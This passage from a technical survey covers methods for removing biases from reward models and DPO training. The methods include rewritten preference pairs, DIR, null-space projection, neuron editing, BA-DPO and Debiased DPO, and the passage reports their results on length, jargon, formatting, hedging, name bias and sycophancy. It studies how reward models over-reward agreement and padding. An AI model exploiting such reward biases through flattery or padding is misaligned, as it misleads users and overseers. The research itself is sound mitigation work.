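|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water. | Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water. |
| Rejected | Boil it for five minutes. | Immerse the egg in water at 100 °C for five minutes to induce coagulation of the yolk proteins. |

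Five minutes is too short in either wording. A reward model that favors technical language will score the rewritten answer too high, and training on the new pair reduces that bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs for each of their five attributes. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in 250 examples from Chatbot Arena so that the training data wouldn't differ too much from ordinary conversations. They then trained their four reward models further on each set.

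Miscalibration, the share of test pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The skew difference, the gap between how often reward models and people favour the version with the attribute, fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The changes in the two measures varied a good deal between attributes. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

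| Attribute | Change in how often the reward models favour it | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

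The reward models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. It may have worsened for structure and sycophancy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. The models hadn't originally overvalued either one, but the new pairs reduced their preference for both.

This is hard to avoid because the answer with the attribute loses in every augmented pair. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the reward models were trained only on such pairs during this stage, so nothing in the data showed when the penalty became too large. The size of the correction then depends on the number of pairs and the length of training. A developer would need to measure the bias first and correct only the attributes the reward model overvalues.

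It is also debatable whether reward models should match human preferences on sycophancy. If people favor agreement too much, a reward model that moves away from their choices may have improved even as its miscalibration rises.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained one set of reward models to correct for length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 rewritten pairs for each. These models favoured the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1%, although people chose it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the rate fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average. For length and jargon, correcting all three attributes together worked nearly as well as correcting them separately, with half to two thirds as many rewritten pairs for each.

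All these figures may overstate the improvement on jargon from other writers, because GPT-4o produced both the training rewrites and the test pairs from the same set of instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's particular way of adding jargon.

### Removing an attribute during reward-model training

Another approach changes the reward model's training objective instead of the preference pairs. ODIN (2024) uses separate outputs for quality and length and penalises the correlation between the quality score and length. The two-output reward model that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used against formatting bias works similarly. A correlation penalty detects only straight-line relationships, so if the reward rises with length up to 300 words and falls afterwards, the correlation can be zero even though length affects every score.

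Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity improves a guess about another. It is zero only when the two are independent. Their method, DIR, has the objective

$$\max\;\; I(c;\; x, y_1, y_2)\; -\; \lambda\, I(c;\; b)$$

where $c$ is the reward model's predicted choice, $b$ records the attribute, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The objective asks for scores that contain as much information as possible about preferences and as little as possible about the attribute.

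Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so Li and colleagues use bounds. For the preference term, raising the lower bound turns out to be the same as minimising the ordinary reward-model loss. For the attribute term, they train a small classifier $q$ to guess $b$ from $h$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. Over a batch of $n$ pairs, the estimate to minimise is

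$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big]$$

The estimate compares the classifier's log-probability for a pair's true label with its average log-probability for the labels of the whole batch. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half the pairs, and the classifier always gives the true label a probability of 90%. The two values are then −0.11 and −1.20, and the estimate is their difference, 1.10. If the representation contains no information about length, the classifier can do no better than giving each label a probability of 50%, so both values are −0.69 and the estimate is zero. Each training step first improves the classifier, then updates the reward model to predict the preferences well while making the labels harder for the classifier to predict.

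In the experiments, $b$ is a category such as "longer" or "shorter", so DIR ignores how much longer an answer is. Two yes-or-no quantities are independent if their correlation is zero, so DIR's advantage over a correlation penalty is its classifier, which can detect length in the representation even when the network encodes it in a complicated way. DIR also removes more than its objective requires, because it suppresses length throughout the representation, along with any information about quality that tends to come with length.

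Li and colleagues tested DIR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on Skywork. The correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR, a small drop but the lowest correlation among the methods they compared. Some long answers deserve their scores, so the correlation should not be zero. Chosen answers in the training data were shorter on average than rejected ones, which is further evidence that a reward model can favour length without an obvious length bias in the labels.

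The effect depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1, the reward model scored 47.9% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, and 88.9% on the easy ones. Raising λ to 10 increased hard accuracy to 64.4% but cut easy accuracy to 74.9%, so the overall score rose only from 69.4% to 70.2%. Wang and colleagues got a very similar tradeoff by reweighting pairs. On RewardBench, the larger λ lowered accuracy considerably, and Li and colleagues chose λ = 1.

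Among policies trained with PPO from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DIR's averaged 66.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for one trained with a standard Skywork reward model. The starting model averaged 62.8. Most of DIR's gain over the starting model came from one trivia test, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 0.9 points. DIR's policy also wrote shorter answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark, at 679 tokens instead of 754, and won 54.3% of comparisons with the starting model.

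DIR reduced planted formatting bias. The reward model favoured bold text in 51.2% of pairs, compared with 89.0% under ordinary training, and lists in 52.0%, compared with 92.5%. Its safety accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.1% to 89.6%.

Li and colleagues planted a simple form of sycophancy by adding "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80% of the training pairs, placing it on the chosen answer 70% of the time. When they then added the phrase to rejected answers in testing, the reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7% with ordinary training, but only from 87.2% to 86.2% with DIR.

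In another version, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers, so there was no bias to remove. DIR's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 90.3% when the phrase appeared in rejected answers, as if the reward model had learned to penalise it. The increase could be due to chance, since the results have no error bars, but it resembles the overcorrection in the augmentation experiments. A fixed phrase is also much easier to detect than agreement with a false claim.

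Correcting two biases at once weakened each correction. With the phrase in 40% of pairs, DIR reached 88.6% accuracy on the misleading test when it targeted only sycophancy and 84.4% when it also targeted length. Ordinary training reached 82.6%.

Li and colleagues also added their attribute term to the DPO loss. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained with plain DPO won 44.1% of comparisons with its starting model. R-DPO raised this to 46.6% and DIR to 49.1%. All three are below 50%, so according to the Arena-Hard judge, DIR mostly limited the harm from DPO training. For a Llama 3 model that had previously received only supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues report average benchmark scores of 60.1 with DIR and 53.3 with plain DPO. But the nine individual scores for DIR average 56.3, which makes the gain 3.1 points instead of the published 6.8.

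### Null-space projection

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without training it again. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. To find where hedging appears in that list, they run the same answers through the model with and without a hedge, average $h$ over each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$. The correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

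$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along $p$. To correct several attributes together, Fein and colleagues make the directions perpendicular to each other and remove each in turn. A few hundred labelled examples per dataset are enough to find a direction.

If the final layer is linear, so that the score is $r = w^{\top}h + c$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(w^{\top}p)(p^{\top}h)$$

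The projection therefore works like a penalty on the attribute, except that it uses the reward model's internal measure of that attribute. Suppose a plain answer has a component of 1 along the padding direction and a padded version has 3. If $w^{\top}p$ is −0.5, the padding lowers the answer's reward by 1 point, and the projection restores that point. If $w^{\top}p$ is positive, the padding raises the reward, and the projection removes the increase. The same procedure can correct a reward model that favors long answers or one that penalizes them.

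The table shows the results for the padding and hedging tests described earlier, before and after projection.

| Reward model | Correct padded answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
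| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |

For the four newer models, accuracy on unpadded solutions changed by less than 1 point. DeBERTa's fall to 46.6% is a success, because its high score on padded solutions came from their length.

Projection nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging. The Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged wrong answer above a plainly stated wrong one in 0.7% of mathematics questions before projection and 60.2% after. When a reward model could identify the right answer, it still scored the plain version of that answer above the hedged one.

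The results for option order were less consistent. On mathematics, projection cut the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. The spread fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 points for the smallest Skywork model and did not fall for the Llama-based Skywork model.

Removing a direction suits these attributes because they should make little or no difference to whether a right answer beats a wrong one. Agreement with the user, however, should earn credit only when the user is right. The direction that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones doesn't encode whether the user is right, so projecting it out weakens both correct and incorrect agreement.

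Projection can make a model much worse, as it did with the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues tested it on mathematics questions it had got wrong by itself, with the user suggesting the correct answer. The model accepted the correction 96.3% of the time before projection and 27.6% afterwards. On questions it had got right, projection also increased how often it gave in to wrong suggestions, from 75.6% to 88.7%. Other combinations of model and dataset did better on wrong suggestions, but usually became worse at accepting helpful ones to a similar degree. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues avoids this particular problem by applying only to prompts with a false claim.

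Fein and colleagues support their explanation by training classifiers on the models' internal representations. The classifiers separated long from short answers almost perfectly in the four newer models, with AUCs above 0.99. They were much worse at separating agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, with AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.77. But these tests aren't equivalent, since the matching test for length would be to separate useful detail from padding. The results are compatible with agreement itself being a simple direction, while the distinction that matters, whether the user is right, is represented elsewhere.

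Fein and colleagues argue that projection cannot correct for sensitivity to particular models' writing styles because style is entangled with content in ways that vary by prompt. They didn't test the correction on rewards, and their classifier check doesn't settle the question. Style was moderately easy to detect, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85, and removing one direction lowered the AUC to about 0.54 for four of the five models. The results were roughly the same for the attributes for which projection works, so style may be more correctable than they suggest.

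### Side effects of projection

Removing a direction can also remove something useful. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when length, hedging, position and stated confidence were corrected together. Fein and colleagues describe this as no meaningful loss, but they allowed a margin of 5 points, about the gap between the top five models on the public ranking. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points from the length correction alone.

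Accuracy doesn't reveal changes in the size of the rewards. In one of the Skywork models, correcting for hedging shrank the average gap between the best and the rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2. If a developer trained a policy on these smaller rewards without changing β, the optimisation would be much weaker, and the policy might look less biased only because it had changed less in training. This problem doesn't arise when the reward model only labels pairs for DPO, because only the order of the scores matters there.

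A correction strength α that improves one reward model can also damage another. In one test, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, and measured whether reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they could answer. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 and vanished at α = 1.5. For AllenAI's model, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at α = 0.5, its best setting, but fell to 0.10 at α = 1.

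All these tests use fixed sets of answers. Choosing the best of many candidates puts more pressure on a corrected reward model.

### Editing individual neurons

Null-space projection acts at the end of the network. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) intervene earlier, on individual neurons, each a single number computed inside the network. They look for neurons whose values vary with five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt.

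Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they calculate how strongly each neuron's value correlates with each attribute. They select those with the highest and lowest correlations and record their median values, $m^*$. When the reward model scores a new answer, the selected neurons take these medians instead of their usual values. If $m(y)$ stands for the values they would normally take for an answer $y$, the comparison between two answers changes from

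$$r(y_1, m(y_1)) - r(y_2, m(y_2)) \quad\text{to}\quad r(y_1, m^*) - r(y_2, m^*)$$

The aim is to score both answers as if they were alike in the five attributes. This works only to the extent that the attributes affect the score through those neurons. If a selected neuron also responds to something useful, that information disappears too.

Shinoda and colleagues tried this on two reward models, GRM with 2 billion parameters and FsfairX with 7 billion. An automatic search set the share of neurons to fix at 1.7% in GRM and under 0.1% in FsfairX. Most neurons that tracked the attributes were in the early layers. Benchmark accuracy changed only slightly. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

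### DPO with corrected and uncorrected labels

The most useful part of the study measures how correcting the reward model affects policies trained on its labels. The model to be trained, either Llama 3 8B Instruct or Gemma 2 9B, had already generated five answers to each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model scored all five, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. Shinoda and colleagues ran DPO with β = 0.1 separately on labels from the ordinary reward model and the edited one. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 results, uncorrected then corrected.

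| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GRM | 37.5% → 41.9% | 47.5% → 50.1% | 2,193 → 2,201 |
| Llama 3, FsfairX | 37.8% → 39.5% | 49.7% → 51.2% | 2,368 → 2,345 |
| Gemma 2, GRM | 58.8% → 59.2% | 57.2% → 56.6% | 1,779 → 1,739 |
| Gemma 2, FsfairX | 55.3% → 57.8% | 58.6% → 60.5% | 1,931 → 1,923 |

Win rates mostly improved, but answers became hardly any shorter. Before DPO, the average length was 1,968 for Llama and 1,507 for Gemma, so nearly all the lengthening from DPO remained. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, correcting GRM's labels reduced Gemma's average number of paragraphs from 8.6 to 7.9, almost back to its starting level, but undid only about an eighth of the increase in length and a sixth of the increase in bold text.

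Correcting GRM's labels reduced the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was longer from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share in which it had more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%. Correcting FsfairX's labels didn't make them less biased overall. The share in which the chosen answer was longer went from 63.2% to 63.4%, and the share in which it had more bold text rose by one percentage point. Yet both policies trained on FsfairX's corrected labels had higher win rates, so a reduction in these biases can't explain their improvement.

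Chance is one possible reason. Shinoda and colleagues repeated the Llama and FsfairX experiment several times, each time leaving one attribute's neurons uncorrected. Leaving the exclamation-mark neurons uncorrected, about 100 of the 1,900 selected, lowered the length-controlled win rate from 39.5% to 37.1%, below the 37.8% from labels with no correction. If such a small change to the reward model can move the result by more than 2 points, gains of about 2 points are weak evidence of improvement without repeated runs.

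Another possibility is that the correction changed which answers the policy learned from. The edited reward model can pick a different best or worst answer from the five, rather than just relabel a fixed pair, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers has a large effect on DPO.

Shinoda and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.001 per character, which changed length far more than the neuron correction did. With GRM's labels, Llama's average answer shrank to 1,571 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose to 44.5%, higher than with the neuron correction, but its raw win rate fell to 40.2%. The penalty had reversed the length bias in the labels, so that the chosen answer was longer in only 26% of pairs.

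As the paper also reports, small corrected reward models matched a 70-billion-parameter one as labellers. But FsfairX matched it on raw win rate with Llama even before correction, at 49.7% to 49.6%.

A better-controlled version of the experiment would fix two answers for every prompt, use the ordinary and edited reward models only to label which answer is chosen, and repeat each run with several seeds.

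## Correcting the DPO loss for a named attribute

A developer who trains with DPO directly on annotators' labels can correct for bias by changing the loss instead of the pairs. Length corrections do this for one attribute. Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), from Ferrara and colleagues, does it for any attribute that the developer can name in advance and detect in an answer. It adds a separate parameter for the annotators' bias, so the policy no longer has to learn that bias to predict their choices.

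### Adding the bias to the loss

In the biased Bradley-Terry model, annotator $k$ judges an answer by its true reward plus $\theta_k\,\delta(y)$, where $\delta(y)$ is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. DPO writes the true reward as the implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z$. The log-odds that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ are then

$$\Big[\beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} + \beta \log Z + \theta_k\,\delta(y_1)\Big] - \Big[\beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \beta \log Z + \theta_k\,\delta(y_2)\Big]$$

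The two copies of $\beta \log Z$ cancel, just as they do in ordinary DPO, because the bias is simply added to the reward. (A bias that multiplied the reward of answers with the attribute would leave part of $\log Z$ behind.) Writing $u$ for DPO's margin between the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u + \theta_k\,\Delta\delta\big)\big], \qquad \Delta\delta = \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)$$

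On a mixed pair, $\Delta\delta$ is 1 if the chosen answer has the attribute and −1 if the rejected one does. On every other pair it is 0, and the loss is the same as DPO's. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together, but only the policy is needed afterwards. If the dataset doesn't record who judged each pair, a single pooled $\theta$ replaces the individual ones.

The bias term changes the weight of each pair. DPO weights a pair by $\sigma(-u)$, the probability it assigns to the rejected answer winning, and BA-DPO weights it by $\sigma(-u - \theta_k\,\Delta\delta)$. The table gives both weights at the start of training, when $u$ is 0, for an annotator whose bias towards Markdown is 1.

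| Which answer uses Markdown | Weight in DPO | Weight in BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Both or neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

BA-DPO gives less weight than DPO to choices that match the annotator's bias, and more weight to choices that go against it. Suppose this annotator judges 100 mixed pairs of equally good answers and chooses Markdown in 73 of them. In DPO, the 73 choices push the policy towards Markdown with a total weight of 36.5, and the other 27 push it away with a total weight of 13.5. In BA-DPO both totals are 19.7, so they cancel and these pairs don't push the policy to use more Markdown.

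BA-DPO estimates the size of the correction, whereas in R-DPO the developer sets it. Each $\theta_k$ starts at zero and rises as long as answers with the corresponding attribute are preferred more often than the loss currently predicts.

### What the votes leave open

Suppose two annotators compare otherwise equally good answers, one with Markdown and one without. The first annotator chooses Markdown 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1, and the second chooses it 88% of the time, a log-odds of 2. Markdown may add nothing to an answer's quality, in which case their biases are 1 and 2. Or it may improve an answer by 1, in which case their biases are 0 and 1. Both explanations predict the same votes, as does any other value for Markdown if the biases shift to match. The votes show only that the second annotator's bias towards Markdown is 1 higher than the first's.

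Ferrara and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity that the bias terms add. If rewards $r$ and biases $\theta$ fit the votes as well as possible, then so do

$$r(x,y) + c\,\delta(y) \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_k - c \quad \text{for every annotator } k$$

for any number $c$. On a mixed pair, the reward difference moves by $c$ in one direction and the bias moves by $c$ in the other. Apart from rewards that are constant within each pair, which DPO can't see either, no other change leaves the fit intact. The differences between annotators are therefore identified and their average isn't.

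The theorem requires a chain of links connecting all the annotators, where two annotators are linked if they judged at least one mixed pair in common. Random assignment usually meets this condition. If the pool splits into separate groups, we can't tell from the votes how the groups differ in bias. If an annotator chose the answer with the attribute in every mixed pair they saw, their estimated bias grows without limit.

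Adding $c$ to the attribute's reward multiplies the policy's odds of showing the attribute by $e^{c/\beta}$. In the example, moving 1 from the biases into the reward leaves every predicted vote unchanged, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies the odds of a Markdown answer by about 22,000.

Someone has to choose $c$, and Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to do so. One keeps the reference model's rate, which treats all of the annotators' shared preference as bias and leaves the policy showing the attribute as often as it did before. The other sets a target rate for the policy, such as an even split between names coded as women's and men's. The choice is normative, because keeping the reference rate accepts whatever pretraining and fine-tuning produced, while setting a target requires a view about which rate is fair. There is arguably a fair rate for names, but not for length, since nobody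 can say how long answers in general ought to be.

### How training settles on the reference rate

The BA-DPO loss does not enforce the reference rate. Training moves the sum of the policy's preference and the shared bias to the level in the votes. Once the sum matches that level, the loss does not affect how it is divided between the two, so the division depends on which moves first. The bias is a single number with its own learning rate of 0.01, while the full network in the smallest model trains at 0.0000005, so the bias normally makes up the difference before the policy has moved far.

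The learning-rate comparison with low-rank adaptation, described earlier for plain DPO, shows that BA-DPO corrects less of the bias when the policy learns faster. At the lower rate, it removed 93% of DPO's shift towards woman-coded names and 84% of the shift towards black-coded ones. At four times that rate, it removed 72% and 55%, although it learned almost the same bias parameter for woman-coded names (0.67 compared with 0.68). By the time the parameter reached that value, the policy had already learned part of the preference. Anyone using the method on a new model has to check the learning rate, because the problem won't show up in the loss.

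Giving each annotator a separate free parameter works poorly for the same reason. A shared parameter moves at every step that contains a mixed pair, but an individual one moves only when its own annotator's votes come up. Under plain gradient descent, the average of $m$ separate biases moves exactly $m$ times more slowly than a shared one. Ferrara and colleagues used Adam, which narrows the gap considerably, but on real labels from 227 annotators the separate parameters still removed only 17% of DPO's lengthening, compared with 51% for the shared one. Assigning the votes to random annotators gave 16%, so the annotators' identities weren't helping.

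Their remedy is to model each annotator's bias as a shared mean plus a personal deviation. Only the mean can affect what the policy learns, because the policy isn't given the annotator's identity, and the two versions produce nearly identical policies. On data with planted biases, the deviations correlate with the true biases at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race, so a developer could use them to identify which way each annotator is biased. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as personal data.

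### Removing the planted name bias

In Signed-UltraFeedback, simulated annotators favour answers signed with certain first names, and plain DPO raises the probability of the favoured names from about 0.5 to between 0.96 and 0.99. The table shows how much of that rise each method removed, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | 0.5B, woman-coded | 0.5B, black-coded | 8B, woman-coded | 8B, black-coded |
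|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-DPO, pooled | 89% | 81% | 95% | 93% |
| BA-DPO, mean plus deviations | 91% | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| Group-DRO | 8% | 11% | 4% | 18% |
| EM-DPO | 9% | 61% | not run | not run |

On Mistral 7B, BA-DPO removed between 90% and 94% of the bias. At 0.5 billion parameters, the pooled version of BA-DPO scored −2.66 for answer quality, keeping nearly all of DPO's improvement. Its KL divergence from the reference was about two thirds of DPO's, so the policy had evidently learned something from the labels other than the names.

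Ferrara and colleagues attribute the lower figures for black-coded names at 0.5 billion parameters to the annotators' disagreement over these names, which keeps the pooled parameter below the average bias. But most of the difference may come from measuring in percentage points. DPO had moved the probability for black-coded names closer to 1, where even a large change in odds is only a few percentage points. In log-odds, the pooled version removed 94% of the shift for woman-coded names and 92% for black-coded names.

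Group-DRO and EM-DPO are designed for annotators who disagree. Group-DRO gives more weight to whichever group of annotators the policy currently fits worst. That does little here because every group favours woman-coded names, and reweighting the groups can't remove a preference they all have. EM-DPO sorts annotators into types, trains a policy for each and mixes the results. When set to find three types, it put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into one. Its 61% for black-coded names comes from mixing in a policy with the opposite bias, and that figure varied widely between seeds.

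The results look weaker in the text the policy writes than in its probabilities for the names, which all the percentages above use. In signatures sampled from the smallest model, pooled BA-DPO removed only about 43% of the rise for black-coded names and about 67% for woman-coded names. The sampling method distorts these rates, as it did for the reference model, and DPO's rates can't exceed 100%. Still, users read samples, so a developer would also need to correct the sampling.

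### Moving a biased policy to a target rate

The target rate gave Ferrara and colleagues a way to repair a policy that plain DPO had already biased. If the policy shows the attribute at rate $p$ and the target is $t$, the preference to add is

$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The 8-billion-parameter DPO policy gave woman-coded names a probability of 0.967. Reaching one half at β = 0.1 takes a $c$ of −0.34.

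The researchers tested this on the 0.5-billion-parameter policies. One policy answered 3,000 new prompts, and they kept the 2,659 answers that ended in a name from the list. They copied each answer, changed the name in the copy, and entered each pair twice, with each version marked as chosen once. This labeling needs no annotator, and the pairs contain no preference. Adding a fixed offset $b = -c$ for the attribute to the DPO margin makes the loss over a pair's two entries smallest at $u = -b$, so the policy can learn only the offset from these pairs.

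The calculated offsets were too small, leaving the probabilities at 0.74 and 0.75. After the researchers increased the offsets, the probabilities averaged 0.50 for woman-coded names and 0.47 for black-coded names over three seeds. Answer length and quality stayed about the same. Sampled signatures again differed from the probabilities. In the run where the researchers checked them, 69% still combined a woman-coded and a black-coded name.

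### Length and formatting with real annotators

Real annotators are a harder test for BA-DPO because they may not vote as it assumes. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. Removing ties leaves 30,847 judgments. Ferrara and colleagues count an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. Under this rule, 59% of judgments concern mixed pairs, where only one answer is long, and the long answer wins 73% of those judgments. Counting every longer answer as long would have made nearly all pairs mixed, leaving almost no data for learning quality separately from length.

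The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the held-out gap (the implicit reward's extra accuracy on mixed pairs) in percentage points.

| Method | 0.5B, tokens | 0.5B, gap | 8B, tokens | 8B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, mean plus deviations | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
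| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of DPO's lengthening. It is hard to say whether half is the right amount, because a longer answer is sometimes better. The small gaps suggest that the implicit reward no longer depends much on length, so the remaining growth may reflect useful content. It may also come from DPO's sum over tokens, which BA-DPO does not change.

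A small gap is also a weaker result than it appears. In an earlier set of the same runs at 0.5 billion parameters, DPO's implicit reward predicted 64.0% of choices between answers of clearly different length and 52.1% of the others. With pooled BA-DPO, the figures were 52.6% and 51.6%. Length therefore accounted for nearly everything DPO had learned to predict about these annotators, and the corrected reward predicts their choices hardly better than chance. The BA-DPO policy did change in other ways. Its quality score rose as much as DPO's, although that score also tends to rise with length.

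R-DPO removed more of the lengthening, between 77% and 89%, but its gap turned negative, meaning that the implicit reward now favoured shorter answers than the annotators did. These results used an α, the strength of the correction, of 0.005. The only other setting Ferrara and colleagues tried, the published 0.02, cut the smallest model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length. An α below 0.005 might have brought the gap close to zero, so BA-DPO's advantage over R-DPO on length may be mainly that it sets this strength automatically. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's at 0.5 billion parameters and about the same length at 8 billion, a worse result than SamPO had in any of the earlier comparisons on standard preference data.

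The formatting test used the same judgments but declared Markdown as the attribute instead of length. At 0.5 billion parameters, BA-DPO reduced DPO's gap of 6.6 points to 0.4 with the pooled parameter and to zero with the mean plus deviations, and the Markdown rate stayed close to the reference model's. At 8 billion, the gap fell from 6.7 to 3.3, though the uncertainty is as large as the remaining gap. The policies trained to correct for length still had Markdown gaps of 5.3 points for SamPO, close to DPO's, and −3.9 for R-DPO. In R-DPO's collapsed run, 70% of answers used Markdown, compared with 62% for DPO in the same set of runs, so penalizing length had apparently made Markdown more common.

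BA-DPO has the same weakness when the developer declares only some of the biases. When the researchers declared gender but not race in the name data, the policy kept practically all of its preference for black-coded names. Only 28% of the shift towards woman-coded names disappeared, because the policy concentrated its signatures on names that are both black-coded and woman-coded. This was a single run, but it suggests that a developer may need to declare every attribute that tends to occur together with the target.

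MultiPref is the only dataset with real annotators in these experiments, and the attributes tested, length and Markdown, are both easy to count. Correcting for agreement with a false claim would require a classifier to detect it, and the correction would be only as good as the classifier. The mathematics allows this correction, since $\delta$ may depend on the prompt as well as the answer.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

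A few annotators known to be unbiased would resolve the ambiguity, because their $\theta$ is zero and their votes would show what the attribute is really worth. Ferrara and colleagues leave this for later work. Xia and colleagues start from something similar. Their Debiased DPO assumes a large set of pairs labelled by an AI judge and a smaller set that also has trusted human labels. Writing $\ell(z)$ for the DPO loss of a pair with label $z$, $\hat z$ for the judge's label and $z$ for the human one, they minimise

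$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_i)\; -\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big]$$

The first sum is ordinary DPO on the judge's $N$ labels. The second uses the $n$ pairs labelled by both humans and the judge to estimate how much the judge's errors distort the loss, and subtracts that amount. The weight $w_j$ allows for the possibility that the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. It is large for pairs that the model behind the AI-labelled answers would be more likely to write than the model behind the human-labelled answers.

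When the judge and the human agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it equals $m$, the policy's margin in favour of the human's choice. For example, if $m$ is 1, the loss is 1.31 under the judge's label and 0.31 under the human's. Each disagreement therefore pushes $m$ upwards with the same force however large it already is, whereas in ordinary DPO the push fades as a pair is learned. The loss alone would let these few margins grow forever, so they stop growing only when training ends.

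Debiased DPO doesn't require anyone to name an attribute. In theory, the human labels correct whatever the judge overvalues, and the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to how often the judge and the human labels disagree. But the method treats human judgment as the standard, so if people also prefer flattering or padded answers, it will reproduce that preference.

Xia and colleagues tested the correction by planting biases in the judges, using models of 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. For summaries, a small Qwen judge always picked the longer text when the two differed by more than 4.5 words. For dialogue, the same judge picked the answer to which it assigned a clearly higher probability. For film reviews, a sentiment classifier picked whichever review came first when its scores for the two were close. The target labels also came from models, a stronger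 reward model for reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue. The table gives win rates measured against the same target preferences.

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

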